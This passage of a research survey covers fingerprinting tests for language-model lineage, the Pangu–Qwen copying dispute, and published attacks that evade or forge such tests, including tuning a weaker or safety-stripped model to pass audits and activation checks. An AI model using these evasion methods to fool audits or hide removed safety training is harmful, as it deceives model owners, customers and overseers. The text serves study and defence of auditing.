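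Of the 60 derived models, Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest score. Meta made it by pruning a model with 8 billion parameters and training the result on the larger model's outputs. It scored 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated models, while every other derived model scored at least 106 above. Its score works out to a similarity of roughly 4%, not far above the highest for any unrelated model. An AUROC of 1 means only that every derived model scored higher than every unrelated one, so it doesn't show that Llama-3.2-1B came fairly close to the unrelated models.

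The test set also covers far fewer than 60 independent origins, because half of the derived models descend from Llama 2. The notes on the models contain the likely error that Ritch found, where the wrong parent is listed for a Nemotron reasoning model. AWM's score for this entry was nearly perfect, so Zeng and colleagues probably compared the model with its real parent.

### Comparing spectra

SELF doesn't need matching because it uses singular values and eigenvalues, which don't change under reordering or the matrix trick for attention. For each of the first eight layers, Zhang and colleagues take the 256 largest values of each kind and scale each list to unit length. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. They call two models related if the distance is below 24.

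Quantized copies of Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had fingerprints at most 0.016 from their parents', and most ordinary fine-tunes were less than 1 away. Heavy retraining moved models much further. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version trained extensively on code, was 21.0 from its parent, and a Llama2-7B pruned to 1.3 billion parameters was 23.3 away. The closest unrelated pair in these tests, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, was 34.5 apart.

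Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, also use singular values, but they include the value and output matrices and allow for added or missing layers. Their method, GhostSpec, computes the distance between every layer of one model and every layer of the other. It then pairs every layer of the shallower model with a layer of the deeper one, keeping the layers in order and minimizing the total distance plus a penalty for each skipped layer. Finally, it converts the average distance into a similarity between 0 and 1.

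This alignment helps when someone inserts layers into a stolen model. An 11-billion-parameter model expanded from Mistral-7B scored 0.98 against its parent. GhostSpec also tolerated pruning 70% of the weights and then retraining, with a score of 0.97.

### Comparing patterns of activity

REEF, a method from 2025, compares activations instead of weights. It gives two models the same prompts and uses CKA to measure how similar their activations are at a chosen layer. Rotation, reordering and rescaling don't change the score. On some prompts, the score also stays high after long retraining. For example, Zhang and colleagues cite a score of 0.99 for Llama2-7B and CodeLlama.

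Liu and colleagues borrowed their method, FNF, from brain imaging. They run ten Wikipedia passages through both models and use independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of neurons in each model that tend to be active together. They record each group's average activity at each word-piece, which gives one sequence per group for each passage. They then compare every sequence from one model with every sequence from the other using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two sequences rise and fall together, regardless of scale. They average the correlations over the ten passages and report the highest of the 64 × 64 results.

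The method compares rises and falls over the same text, so the models can have different numbers of neurons or layers. SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by expanding Mistral-7B from 32 to 48 layers, scored 0.57 against its parent. REEF gave the same pair only 0.32.

The table summarises the published results for the two spectral methods and FNF. SELF measures distance, so low numbers mean similar models, while high numbers mean similar models in the other two columns.

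| Change | SELF distance | GhostSpec similarity | FNF correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Long further training | 12.7 to 21.0 | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Pruning | 2.8 to 23.3 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Merging | 2.1 to 2.2 | 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Reordering or rescaling | below 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Added layers | not reported | 0.98 | 0.57 to 0.58 |
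| Models from different families | 34.5 or more | 0.00 to 0.78 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

A low FNF score is not a reliable sign of heavy modification. Vicuna had the lowest score of the fine-tuned models, though it had far less extra training than CodeLlama. It was compared with a sibling, Llama 2's chat version, so some of the gap may come from the chat version's own training. But CodeLlama and another heavily retrained sibling both scored above 0.8 against the same chat model.

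### A few statistics for each layer

The simplest of these fingerprints comes from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the July 2025 study that began the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model. For each layer it takes the query, key, value and output matrices and computes the standard deviation of the numbers in each one. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves. The method shifts and scales each curve to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then computes the correlation

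ρ = corr(S_A, S_B)

between each curve of model A and the matching curve of model B. If the models have different numbers of layers, it stretches the shorter curve by interpolation.

The curves stayed nearly the same when NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B and when two other projects trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason. They also stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled Qwen-1.8B. The study presents these cases mostly as overlapping plots and sets no threshold for calling two models related.

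Zeng and colleagues retested this method, along with HuRef and REEF, on their own 150 pairs. The table gives the share of derived models each method recognised when allowed to wrongly match at most 1% of unrelated pairs. With only 90 unrelated pairs, this limit allows no wrong matches.

| Modification | AWM | HuRef | *Intrinsic Fingerprint* | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
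| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Multimodal extension | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Upcycling | 100% | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Pruning | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Continued pre-training | 100% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 87% | 75% | 30% |

Zeng and colleagues both chose the test set and designed AWM, the winning method, so AWM's lead may be smaller on models somebody else picks. The differences between rows are probably more dependable. All four methods recognise models after ordinary fine-tuning. The older weight-based methods do worst on continued pre-training and pruning. REEF fails on whole categories, largely because it scores so many unrelated pairs highly that a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes the derived pairs.

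### Merged and distilled models

Merging combines the weights of several models, and it leaves a remarkably clear trace. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, sample weights at the same positions in every model. Most merging methods are roughly weighted averages, so if y is the sample from the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on are the samples from its parents,

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1.

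Ordinary least squares works badly here because parents fine-tuned from a common base are almost identical. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 lets the method use the differences between the parents, which usually point in quite different directions. The maker of Monarch-7B published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

However, the examiner has to supply the candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 0.44. A small contribution can also go undetected. SELF missed a model called dot-v2.7 because its maker had mixed in only a little of the parent.

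Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", leaves no such trace. A student that starts from random weights never receives any of the teacher's weights. Many different sets of weights can produce similar answers, so training need not lead to the teacher's. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore describe distillation as invisible to every method that compares weights.

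SELF's results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues tested three models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its large R1 model, and all three were at a distance of less than 5 from their listed parents. Those parents were Qwen and Llama models, whose weights DeepSeek had used as the starting point. The fingerprint correctly identified where the students' weights came from but did not show that R1 had been their teacher.

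Whether this counts as a failure depends on how "copy" is defined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gave its annotators a definition that requires a derived model to use another model's weights, so a student trained from random weights would not count. An owner whose licence forbids training on a model's outputs may want a broader definition, and would then need evidence from the student's behaviour.

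### How similar unrelated models look

A lineage test can lead to an accusation of theft, so avoiding false matches matters at least as much as recognizing a model after it has been changed. Methods differ widely in the similarity scores they give independently trained models. On Zeng and colleagues' 90 unrelated pairs, AWM averaged below 0.5% and HuRef below 4%. REEF averaged between 42% and 48%, with some pairs above 95%.

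REEF's scores also depend heavily on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama2-7B with Mistral-7B and got a score of 0.20 with questions about common misconceptions but 0.68 with sentences from film reviews. An accuser could choose the prompts that give the higher score. HuRef also takes an input, and they found one that raised the similarity of Llama2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without changing either model. Methods that use only the weights avoid this problem because they have no input for an accuser to choose.

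An FNF score of about 0.55 can't show whether one model was copied from another or the same company trained both on similar data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 against the earlier Qwen1.5-7B and 0.54 against the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, about the same as SOLAR scored against the model whose weights it contains. Liu and colleagues treat the Qwen scores as successful recognition of a family. Taking the highest of 4,096 correlations probably also raises the scores of unrelated models.

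The thresholds also need some caution. Zhang and colleagues chose their cut-off of 24 because it gave the best accuracy, 99.6%, on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven lineages, and they report that same accuracy as the method's result. Any cut-off from 22 to 26 kept accuracy above 99%, so this choice probably mattered little. The choice of layers mattered more, because using the last eight instead of the first eight would have placed some unrelated models closer together than some related ones.

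Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 55 pairs, using the threshold that worked best for each method on those same pairs. GhostSpec's F1 score, which combines the share of related pairs it finds with the share of its matches that are correct, was 0.987, which works out to one mistake. A threshold fixed in advance might have produced more mistakes.

These studies also have few unrelated models to compare, because training a large model from scratch is expensive. The 90 unrelated pairs in the AWM tests come from only 20 models, each appearing in nine pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, zero errors in 90 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

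Small error rates add up when an examiner checks a model against many possible parents. If a test wrongly matched 0.1% of unrelated pairs, and an examiner ran independent comparisons between each upload and 37 well-known models, the test would link about 4% of unrelated uploads to at least one of those models. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million repositories, so checking uploads at that scale could produce many false matches.

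### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub. It alleged that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models' curves correlated at 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

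The post also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as Zhang (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. The post's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying it had not built the model by further training another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). By then the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained.

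The copyright notice is fairly weak evidence. It suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is consistent with Huawei's statement, but developers can run the same code with weights they trained themselves.

The 0.927 correlation is stronger evidence, but it is less decisive than it looks. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and smooth curves that short can easily resemble each other by chance. Different models within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9. When Zeng and colleagues retested the method, derived pairs scored on average only 1.4 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs, compared with 303 for AWM. They warn that such statistics may produce false positives.

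Wang and colleagues later compared the same models with GhostSpec. Pangu scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 against a mathematical fine-tune of that model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which Alibaba derived from Qwen2.5-14B, scored lower against its parent, at 0.87. Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which came from different companies, still scored 0.78 against each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that a connection is possible but needs further evidence to confirm.

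This is a reasonable conclusion. Two different measurements gave the pair unusually high scores, which makes coincidence less likely. But both methods also give high scores to some apparently unrelated models. AWM leaves a wider gap between related and unrelated models, so it would be more informative, but its published tests don't include Pangu.

### Letting a test abstain

Bin Adil and Aamir drew on this dispute when they designed modelDNA. They write that people argued for days over the figure of 0.927 until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs. Their tool therefore prints those background scores beside every result. It combines the curves of layer statistics, the small vectors that rescale activations between layers, sampled weights, and singular values into a probability that the model derives from a given parent.

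The tool reports a match only when the probability is 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. If it can't compute one of the signals, for example because two matrices have different shapes, it uses the average value for unrelated models, so a missing measurement can't raise the probability of a match.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on 13 derived models whose makers had documented the parent, along with 107 unrelated pairs. All 13 scored at least 0.94 and matched the right parent. The unrelated pairs all scored below 0.90, with a maximum of 0.66. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the inconclusive range as empty, but that maximum falls inside it. A test that declared a match for every score above 0.50 would have made at least one false accusation, so the option to abstain had some value even in this small sample.

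The tool misses some real matches because it abstains. For AlphaMonarch-7B, which was made through a chain of merges, it could identify only the right family. It gave no verdict on one quantized copy, although the true parent ranked first. For SOLAR, it reported no match and a difference in the number of layers. A reader could easily mistake "no match" for evidence that SOLAR is independent, so an explicit abstention would have been better. The tool's probabilities are also uncertain, because Bin Adil and Aamir fitted them on artificial models and had only 13 real derivatives to check them against.

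### A match does not mean the safety training is intact

Zhang and colleagues included a version of Qwen2.5-7B labelled "abliterated", a common name for models modified to remove refusals. Its distance from the base model was 0.6330, the same as for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-following version. Removing the refusals probably left the query and key matrices of the first eight layers unchanged, so SELF had no difference between the two models to detect. The result is correct for a lineage test, because both models come from Qwen2.5-7B.

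More sensitive thresholds would not solve this. Llama-2-7B-Chat differs from the base model partly because Meta gave it safety training, yet AWM scores the two as 99.93% similar. A model fine-tuned on financial data also scores 99.93%. SELF measures a distance from the base of 0.82 for the chat model and 0.85 for the financial model. Neither score distinguishes a change to a model's safety training from a change to its knowledge of finance. Distinguishing them requires a measurement tied to refusal itself, such as the refusal vectors that Xu and Sheng compare.

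## Model fingerprints under attacks designed to defeat them

In almost all experiments so far, the people who changed the model ignored its fingerprint. A thief who has read the paper behind a lineage test can find out what the score depends on and change that, as the program Mossad did with plagiarism detectors. How hard this is depends mainly on what the examiner measures. If the fingerprint comes from the model's answers, a thief who sells access to the model can tamper with those answers without altering the model. Changing a fingerprint taken from the weights or activations requires altering the model while keeping it useful.

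### Tests that rely on a model's answers

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten fingerprinting schemes. Their adversary is a company that has a model's weights and sells access to it. The model's owner can only send questions and read the replies. The company knows how the fingerprinting method works and can run or retrain the model as it likes, but it doesn't know the random choices that produced the owner's questions. It also has no other model of the same quality, or it would have little reason to steal this one.

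The attack success rate is the share of fingerprint questions that no longer produce a match. An attack that made the model output gibberish would score 100%, so Nasery and colleagues also measured utility. Utility is the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks (following instructions, mathematics, difficult science questions and trivia), relative to its accuracy without the attack. They used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with about 1 and 8 billion parameters.

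The attacks had a success rate of 100% against eight schemes, 94% against EditMF and 65% against a watermarking scheme, usually with little loss of utility. They exploited four weaknesses: owners look for fixed replies, models are too confident in replies they have memorised, some test questions look unnatural, and watermarks leave statistical traces.

Seven of the ten schemes train the model to give a secret reply to a secret question. If the owner checks for the exact wording, the company can evade the check by changing only the beginning of the reply. The owner can instead accept any reply that contains the right keyword, but even then the attack on one such scheme, Instructional Fingerprints, succeeded every time and reduced the model's utility by less than 5%. The loss is small because the model is far more confident in memorised replies than in ordinary ones, so the company can recognise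 the memorised replies and change only those. Training the model to be less confident in them doesn't solve this, because it then forgets the secret reply more easily during ordinary fine-tuning.

The watermarking scheme makes a model statistically favor certain words in replies about chosen subjects, such as mathematics or health. Nasery and colleagues found clear signs of this preference in about 35% of the passages they generated on other subjects, which was enough for an attacker to learn part of the pattern and suppress it.

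Only two of the schemes, ROFL and ProFLingo, are intrinsic. Both search for strings of characters that make one model, but not others, give a particular reply. The strings look like fragments of several languages jumbled together. A small language model can tell ROFL's strings from real users' questions almost perfectly, so the company can refuse to answer them.

These attacks all run in the software between the model and its users. An examiner who has the checkpoint can ask it the same questions directly, so the fingerprints may still have been in the models despite the attacks' perfect scores against ROFL and ProFLingo. Nasery and colleagues also left out fingerprints computed from weights or activations, such as HuRef and REEF. Their results suggest that fingerprints can fail owners who can only query a suspect model, but they don't show how well fingerprints would work for an examiner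 with the weights.

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar success against three of the same embedded marks. Its two attacks suppressed 90 to 100% of the secret replies without changing the weights. Further fine-tuning on ordinary data suppressed none of them, so a mark's resilience to ordinary training did not predict its resilience to attack.

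### Developers' attacks on their own fingerprints

Several developers of white-box fingerprints, which require access to the weights or activations, have tried to defeat their own methods. Zhang and colleagues attacked SELF, which treats two models as related if the distance between them is below 24. Their attacker knows exactly which weights the fingerprint uses and retrains Llama2-7B to increase its distance from the original. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over four random seeds.

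The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower is better. They considered anything above 60 unacceptable because a much older kind of network can do better. By step 9 of the attack, the model performed significantly worse, but its fingerprint was still less than 17 away from the original.

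Another attack was meant to make Llama2-7B pass for the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. By step 15, the model's perplexity had risen as high as 4,071 on one test. Its fingerprint had moved a distance of only about 6 from the original and was still 52.7 from Qwen's, down from 57.4 before the attack.

The attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on SELF failed, and they conclude that it resists both evasion and forgery. But the attacked model stopped working within 15 steps, so the attack may have been clumsy, and a real thief could proceed more slowly. Ordinary training has already moved models further than this attack did while keeping them useful. For example, Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is at a distance of 21.0 from its parent. It would be a much harder test if a thief with a large budget deliberately pushed a model the remaining distance to 24.

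Wang and colleagues tried a similar attack on GhostSpec, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They found it difficult to change the model's singular values much without hurting its performance, and they infer that these values are closely tied to what the model can do. The evidence for this general conclusion is weak because it comes from one small model.

*REEF* (2024), which introduced the activation test of the same name, describes two attempts to evade it. Training a model both to do its task and to differ from the original did not lower the similarity score. Training it only to differ lowered the score but made the model's outputs meaningless. The training targeted the similarity between the models' final outputs, whereas the fingerprint compares activations inside the network, so an attack that targeted those activations might have done better.

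REEF may also seem resilient because it gives high similarity scores even to unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied REEF to 672 pairs of unrelated models. The average score was 0.728, and every pair scored at least 0.5, the usual cut-off for calling models related. To evade the test, a thief would have to make a stolen copy less similar to the original than these unrelated models are to each other.

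*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers an adversary who distils a stolen model into a student with a different architecture. When the student was accurate, the lineage test detected the relationship 76% of the time. The test therefore missed about one stolen model in four, although the paper calls this "almost perfect detection".

### Prompts the thief has not seen

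Tang and colleagues designed their own method, TrFP, to avoid REEF's false matches. It measures how much each layer changes the activations instead of comparing the activations directly. If h_l is the list of activations entering layer l at the last word-piece of a prompt, they compute

ρ_l = ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If a layer turns (3, 4) into (3, 5), for example, the change has length 1 and the input has length 5, so ρ is 0.2. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change these lengths. Tang and colleagues add two related numbers, the change in ρ from one layer to the next and the total distance moved since the first layer. They standardise all three and compare the two models by cosine similarity, averaged over 200 prompts and all the matched layers.

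With a similarity cut-off of 0.5, TrFP correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Tang and colleagues then attacked it by retraining Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps each with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. Their attacker knew the whole method except for the owner's prompts, and trained on 200 questions about common misconceptions from the public collection TruthfulQA. On these questions, the similarity fell rapidly towards −1, the lowest possible value. On the owner's 200 prompts, taken from ToxiGen, a collection of text about toxicity, it stayed above 0.5 throughout. Stronger attacks lowered it only slightly more and increasingly damaged the models.

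The gap between the two sets of prompts is good evidence that keeping prompts private can help. However, an attacker who had read the paper would probably practise on ToxiGen, TrFP's default collection, and could also practise on several collections at once. Tang and colleagues found that five collections all separated one Qwen model's relative from unrelated models. Prompts are therefore easy to replace, but an attacker also has plenty of realistic practice material.

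*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when prompts leak. Its fingerprint uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as a statement that parallel lines never intersect and one that they always do. The method records how changing the word shifts a model's attention, and compares models using CKA, the similarity score that REEF also uses. The researchers gave an attacker part of a pool of 60 pairs, and 96 training steps in which to alter a model related to the reference. Both models were from the Gemma-2 family. The table gives the altered model's similarity to the reference.

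| Pairs leaked | On the leaked pairs | On the rest of the pool | On 60 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| 36 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| 48 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

The attack substantially lowered the similarity on the 12 leaked pairs from 0.992, but had almost no effect on new pairs, even when the attacker had seen 48 of the original 60. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a private reserve of prompts.

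But their attack was flawed because it aimed to shrink the shifts in attention, and CKA does not depend on their overall scale. Halving every shift would leave the score unchanged. They acknowledge that the attack did not target the score directly and describe the experiment as a pilot. The attack transferred poorly to new prompts, but one that targeted the score directly might transfer better.

### Why tests by developers deserve caution

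Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, went through a similar stage. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks but had done so incompletely. This shows that a developer's failure to break a defence can be weak evidence that it works. It doesn't show that every such defence fails, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as instructive examples.

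The tests of white-box fingerprints have some of the same warning signs. REEF and AttnDiff attacked something other than the score they were defending. SELF's attack ruined the model within a few steps, and TrFP's attacker practised on a different kind of prompt from the owner's. None of the four papers tested a long, expensive attack by someone trying different approaches. Developers also have little incentive to spend months breaking a method they are about to publish.

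Comparisons by rival developers are useful but inconclusive. At a cut-off of 0.5, REEF wrongly matched none of 33 unrelated models in the AttnDiff study but all 672 unrelated pairs in the TrFP study. The AttnDiff study's figures imply that AttnDiff cleared 25 of the 33 models at a cut-off of 0.25. In the TrFP study, it cleared only 28.6% of unrelated pairs at 0.5, although the higher cut-off should have made them easier to clear. The two groups used different models and prompts, and these choices evidently matter a great deal. An owner who wants to rely on a published error rate should first repeat the test on models and prompts like those in the dispute.

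Bin Adil and Aamir are more cautious about modelDNA and do not claim that it can withstand every adversary. It uses four kinds of evidence, so an adversary has to defeat several measurements at once. It also reports each kind separately, so that users can see patterns that might be a sign of deliberate disguise, such as low direct similarity but similar singular values. Bin Adil and Aamir also require every kind of similarity to count towards a match. Otherwise a thief could lower the overall score by making the models more similar on one of the measurements.

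### Which secrets an examiner can replace

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except a key is public. Tang and colleagues treat the set of prompts as the key. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) apply the principle more strictly in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. They argue that an audit is credible only if outsiders can check what kind of questions it uses, so they assume that the attacker also knows the kind of questions and lacks only the particular ones.

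*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Its fingerprint uses specially prepared prompts to test which of two words a model prefers. An attacker who knew the prompts and the word pairs could evade it completely. An attacker who knew the method and the starting prompt but not the word pairs was much less successful, and one who knew only the general method hardly succeeded.

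Secrets also differ in how easily an examiner can replace them after use. An owner who sends a planted question to a company it suspects reveals that question, and cannot plant another in copies already in circulation. The models that Nasery and colleagues tested held either 16 or 128 planted questions, so an owner could run out.

Prompts for an activation fingerprint are much easier to replace, because the examiner only has to run both models on the new prompts, without retraining either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that 60 pairs take about five minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on one graphics card. If the examiner runs the suspect checkpoint privately, the test doesn't reveal the prompts.

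SELF uses fixed parts of the weights, so it has no secret to protect or replace. ModelDNA reads only a sample of the weights, but a formula determines their positions and its code is public, so a thief can work out which weights to change. Bin Adil and Aamir keep the formula fixed because changing it would invalidate all their stored fingerprints. An examiner could use a secret formula, but would have to measure the 37 reference models again. Measuring a model with 7 billion parameters takes about two minutes. A secret formula would hide only which weights are sampled, so it would do little against a thief who changed all of them.

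Test results can leak information about the prompts even if the prompts themselves stay hidden. If a platform shows an uploader the score for each altered checkpoint they submit, the uploader can keep the changes that lower the score and discard the others, much as Mossad did. A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit of information per attempt, while a precise score can reveal much more. The platform can limit the number of attempts, withhold the scores and change the prompts between tests. The attackers in the TrFP and AttnDiff experiments learned nothing from the examiner's results, so those experiments don't show how quickly such feedback would help an attacker.

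### False claims of ownership

Secret prompts protect an honest owner from a thief, but they also make it easier for a dishonest owner to cheat, because nobody else can check how the owner chose them. *FIT-Print* (2025) defines a false-claim attack as a developer's claim to own a model that somebody else trained independently. The developer creates a fingerprint that will match other people's models, registers it as genuine and later uses it as evidence of ownership.

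*FIT-Print* tested three existing methods this way. After the attack, independent models were on average about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. Registering a fingerprint in advance stops the accuser from tailoring it to a suspect who appears later, but it doesn't help if the fingerprint already matches almost every model.

One scheme, by Lukas, relies on adversarial examples that are supposed to work on stolen copies but not on independent models. To find them, the owner trains both kinds of model and looks for inputs that separate the two. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) examines how an accuser could misuse this and similar schemes. Because the accuser's comparison models are part of the evidence, the paper adds a check on how they were trained, to make false claims as difficult as possible.

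*FIT-Print* proposes a fingerprint that requires specific, targeted outputs, which are harder to reproduce on an independent model. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, think such fingerprints could still transfer, though less easily. To make a false claim against HuRef, they relied on a specially chosen input, which weights-only methods such as SELF don't take.

An owner can also make a false accusation in good faith. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and the usual version of CKA gave them a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001, but with that formula, seven models with no known common ancestor still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training apparently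 makes the activations of independent models more alike, so high similarity on its own is poor evidence of copying.

### Making one model pass for another

Forgery by whoever controls the suspect model is closer to the problem of passing off a stripped checkpoint as the original. Zhang, Li and Wang consider a company that advertises a strong model but serves a cheaper, weaker one. In an attack they call GhostPrint, the company fine-tunes the weaker model to pass its customers' tests.

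The attack was tried against three tests. LLMmap uses revealing questions, such as which model is answering, to identify the model from among 52. LLM-idiosyncrasies classifies answers to everyday questions by their style. Model Equality Testing statistically compares the suspect model's answers with the genuine model's. The attacker could practise on the same kinds of question but not on those in the final test. The table shows how often the weak model passed before and after the attack.

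| Forgery | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3 3.8B as Phi-3 14B | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0% → 6% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 7% |

The genuine strong models passed between 77% and 100% of the time. The forged Gemma model passed LLMmap slightly more often than the real one, which passed 92% of the time. The forgeries didn't gain the abilities of the models they imitated, so a customer could notice the difference by testing those abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma 2B scored about 38% both before and after the attack, compared with 59% for Gemma 7B.

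Zhang, Li and Wang offer a partial explanation of why hiding the exact questions helped so little. Let W be one matrix of weights in the strong model, Ŵ the matching matrix in the forgery, and R the difference between the two before the attack. Cheap fine-tuning can change the matrix in only r independent directions. The expected error on a random test question x, for the best such change, satisfies

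E‖Wx − Ŵx‖² ≤ ‖R‖² (λ_{r+1} + λ_{r+2} + …),

where ‖R‖ is R's largest singular value and the λs measure how much the questions vary in each direction, from the largest variation to the smallest. If the questions vary in only r directions, the right-hand side is zero and the forger can match the strong model's matrix exactly on all of them, including those they haven't seen. The theorem covers a single matrix, so it doesn't prove that a whole model can be forged. But it does suggest that examiners should make their questions varied as well as secret.

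The experiments only partly support this. LLMmap uses narrow questions, and it was the easiest test to fool within a model family, but it resisted nearly all the forgeries across families. The other two tests both use varied everyday questions, yet forgers fooled the style classifier far more often than the statistical comparison. The way the examiner analyses the answers therefore matters too.

Using several tests together doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhang, Li and Wang trained one Phi-3 forgery against all three tests, and it passed them 77%, 51% and 53% of the time. They report the pass rates separately, so it isn't clear how often the same model would pass all three in a single audit.

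Someone hiding the removal of safety training has an easier starting point than these forgers. Their checkpoint is derived from the model it imitates, so it already matches on most measurements, and they need to forge only the ones that changed when the safety training was removed. Imitating the original model's answers to harmful questions would defeat the purpose of an uncensored model, but passing an activation test doesn't necessarily require the model to refuse. The uploader may be able to train the checkpoint to restore the expected activations while it still answers harmful questions, which is the threat Hurtado studies.

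## Safety-removal tests on public checkpoints

Anyone who wants to test a detector on models without safety training can download thousands of them. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025 the search had found the 8,608 repositories that Messenger cites, spread over 1,303 accounts. People had downloaded them at least 43 million times, compared with 38.4 million downloads for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face and GitHub openly offer altered models and tools for making more. People run these models on their own computers, where the original developers cannot see how they are used.

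The count is only a rough guide to how many models have lost their safety training. The search terms included "roleplay", which describes what a model is for, not whether anyone removed its safety training. Many repositories probably also hold the same model in different formats. More than half use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and a single account hosts 1,593 of them. But the search also missed any altered model whose uploader described it in other words.

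Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 originals. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the originals with 19.2%. An earlier version of the study, posted a month before, used a different AI model to grade the answers and gave 74.1% and 18.8%. Sokhansanj also graded 300 answers by hand. The earlier grader matched the hand grades on compliance 89% of the time, and its replacement, GPT-5, matched them 99.7% of the time, so the 80.0% figure is probably more accurate.

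These averages hide some overlap. In the earlier version, one of the five originals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, complied with 41% of the requests, although nobody had set out to remove its safety training. A high compliance rate alone therefore doesn't show that someone has tampered with a model.

### Three signs of missing safety training

Messenger's scanner, AMS, measures the separation between activations on harmful and harmless prompts for three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override a model's instructions, and requests that a model should refuse. Each concept has 16 pairs of prompts. AMS uses the layer with the widest separation, and a scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. A separation above 3.5 passes, one between 2 and 3.5 triggers a warning, and one below 2 means AMS has found no safety training. If the examiner has a reference model, AMS also checks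 that the direction between the two groups has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the same direction in the reference model, and that the separation differs from the reference model's by less than 20%.

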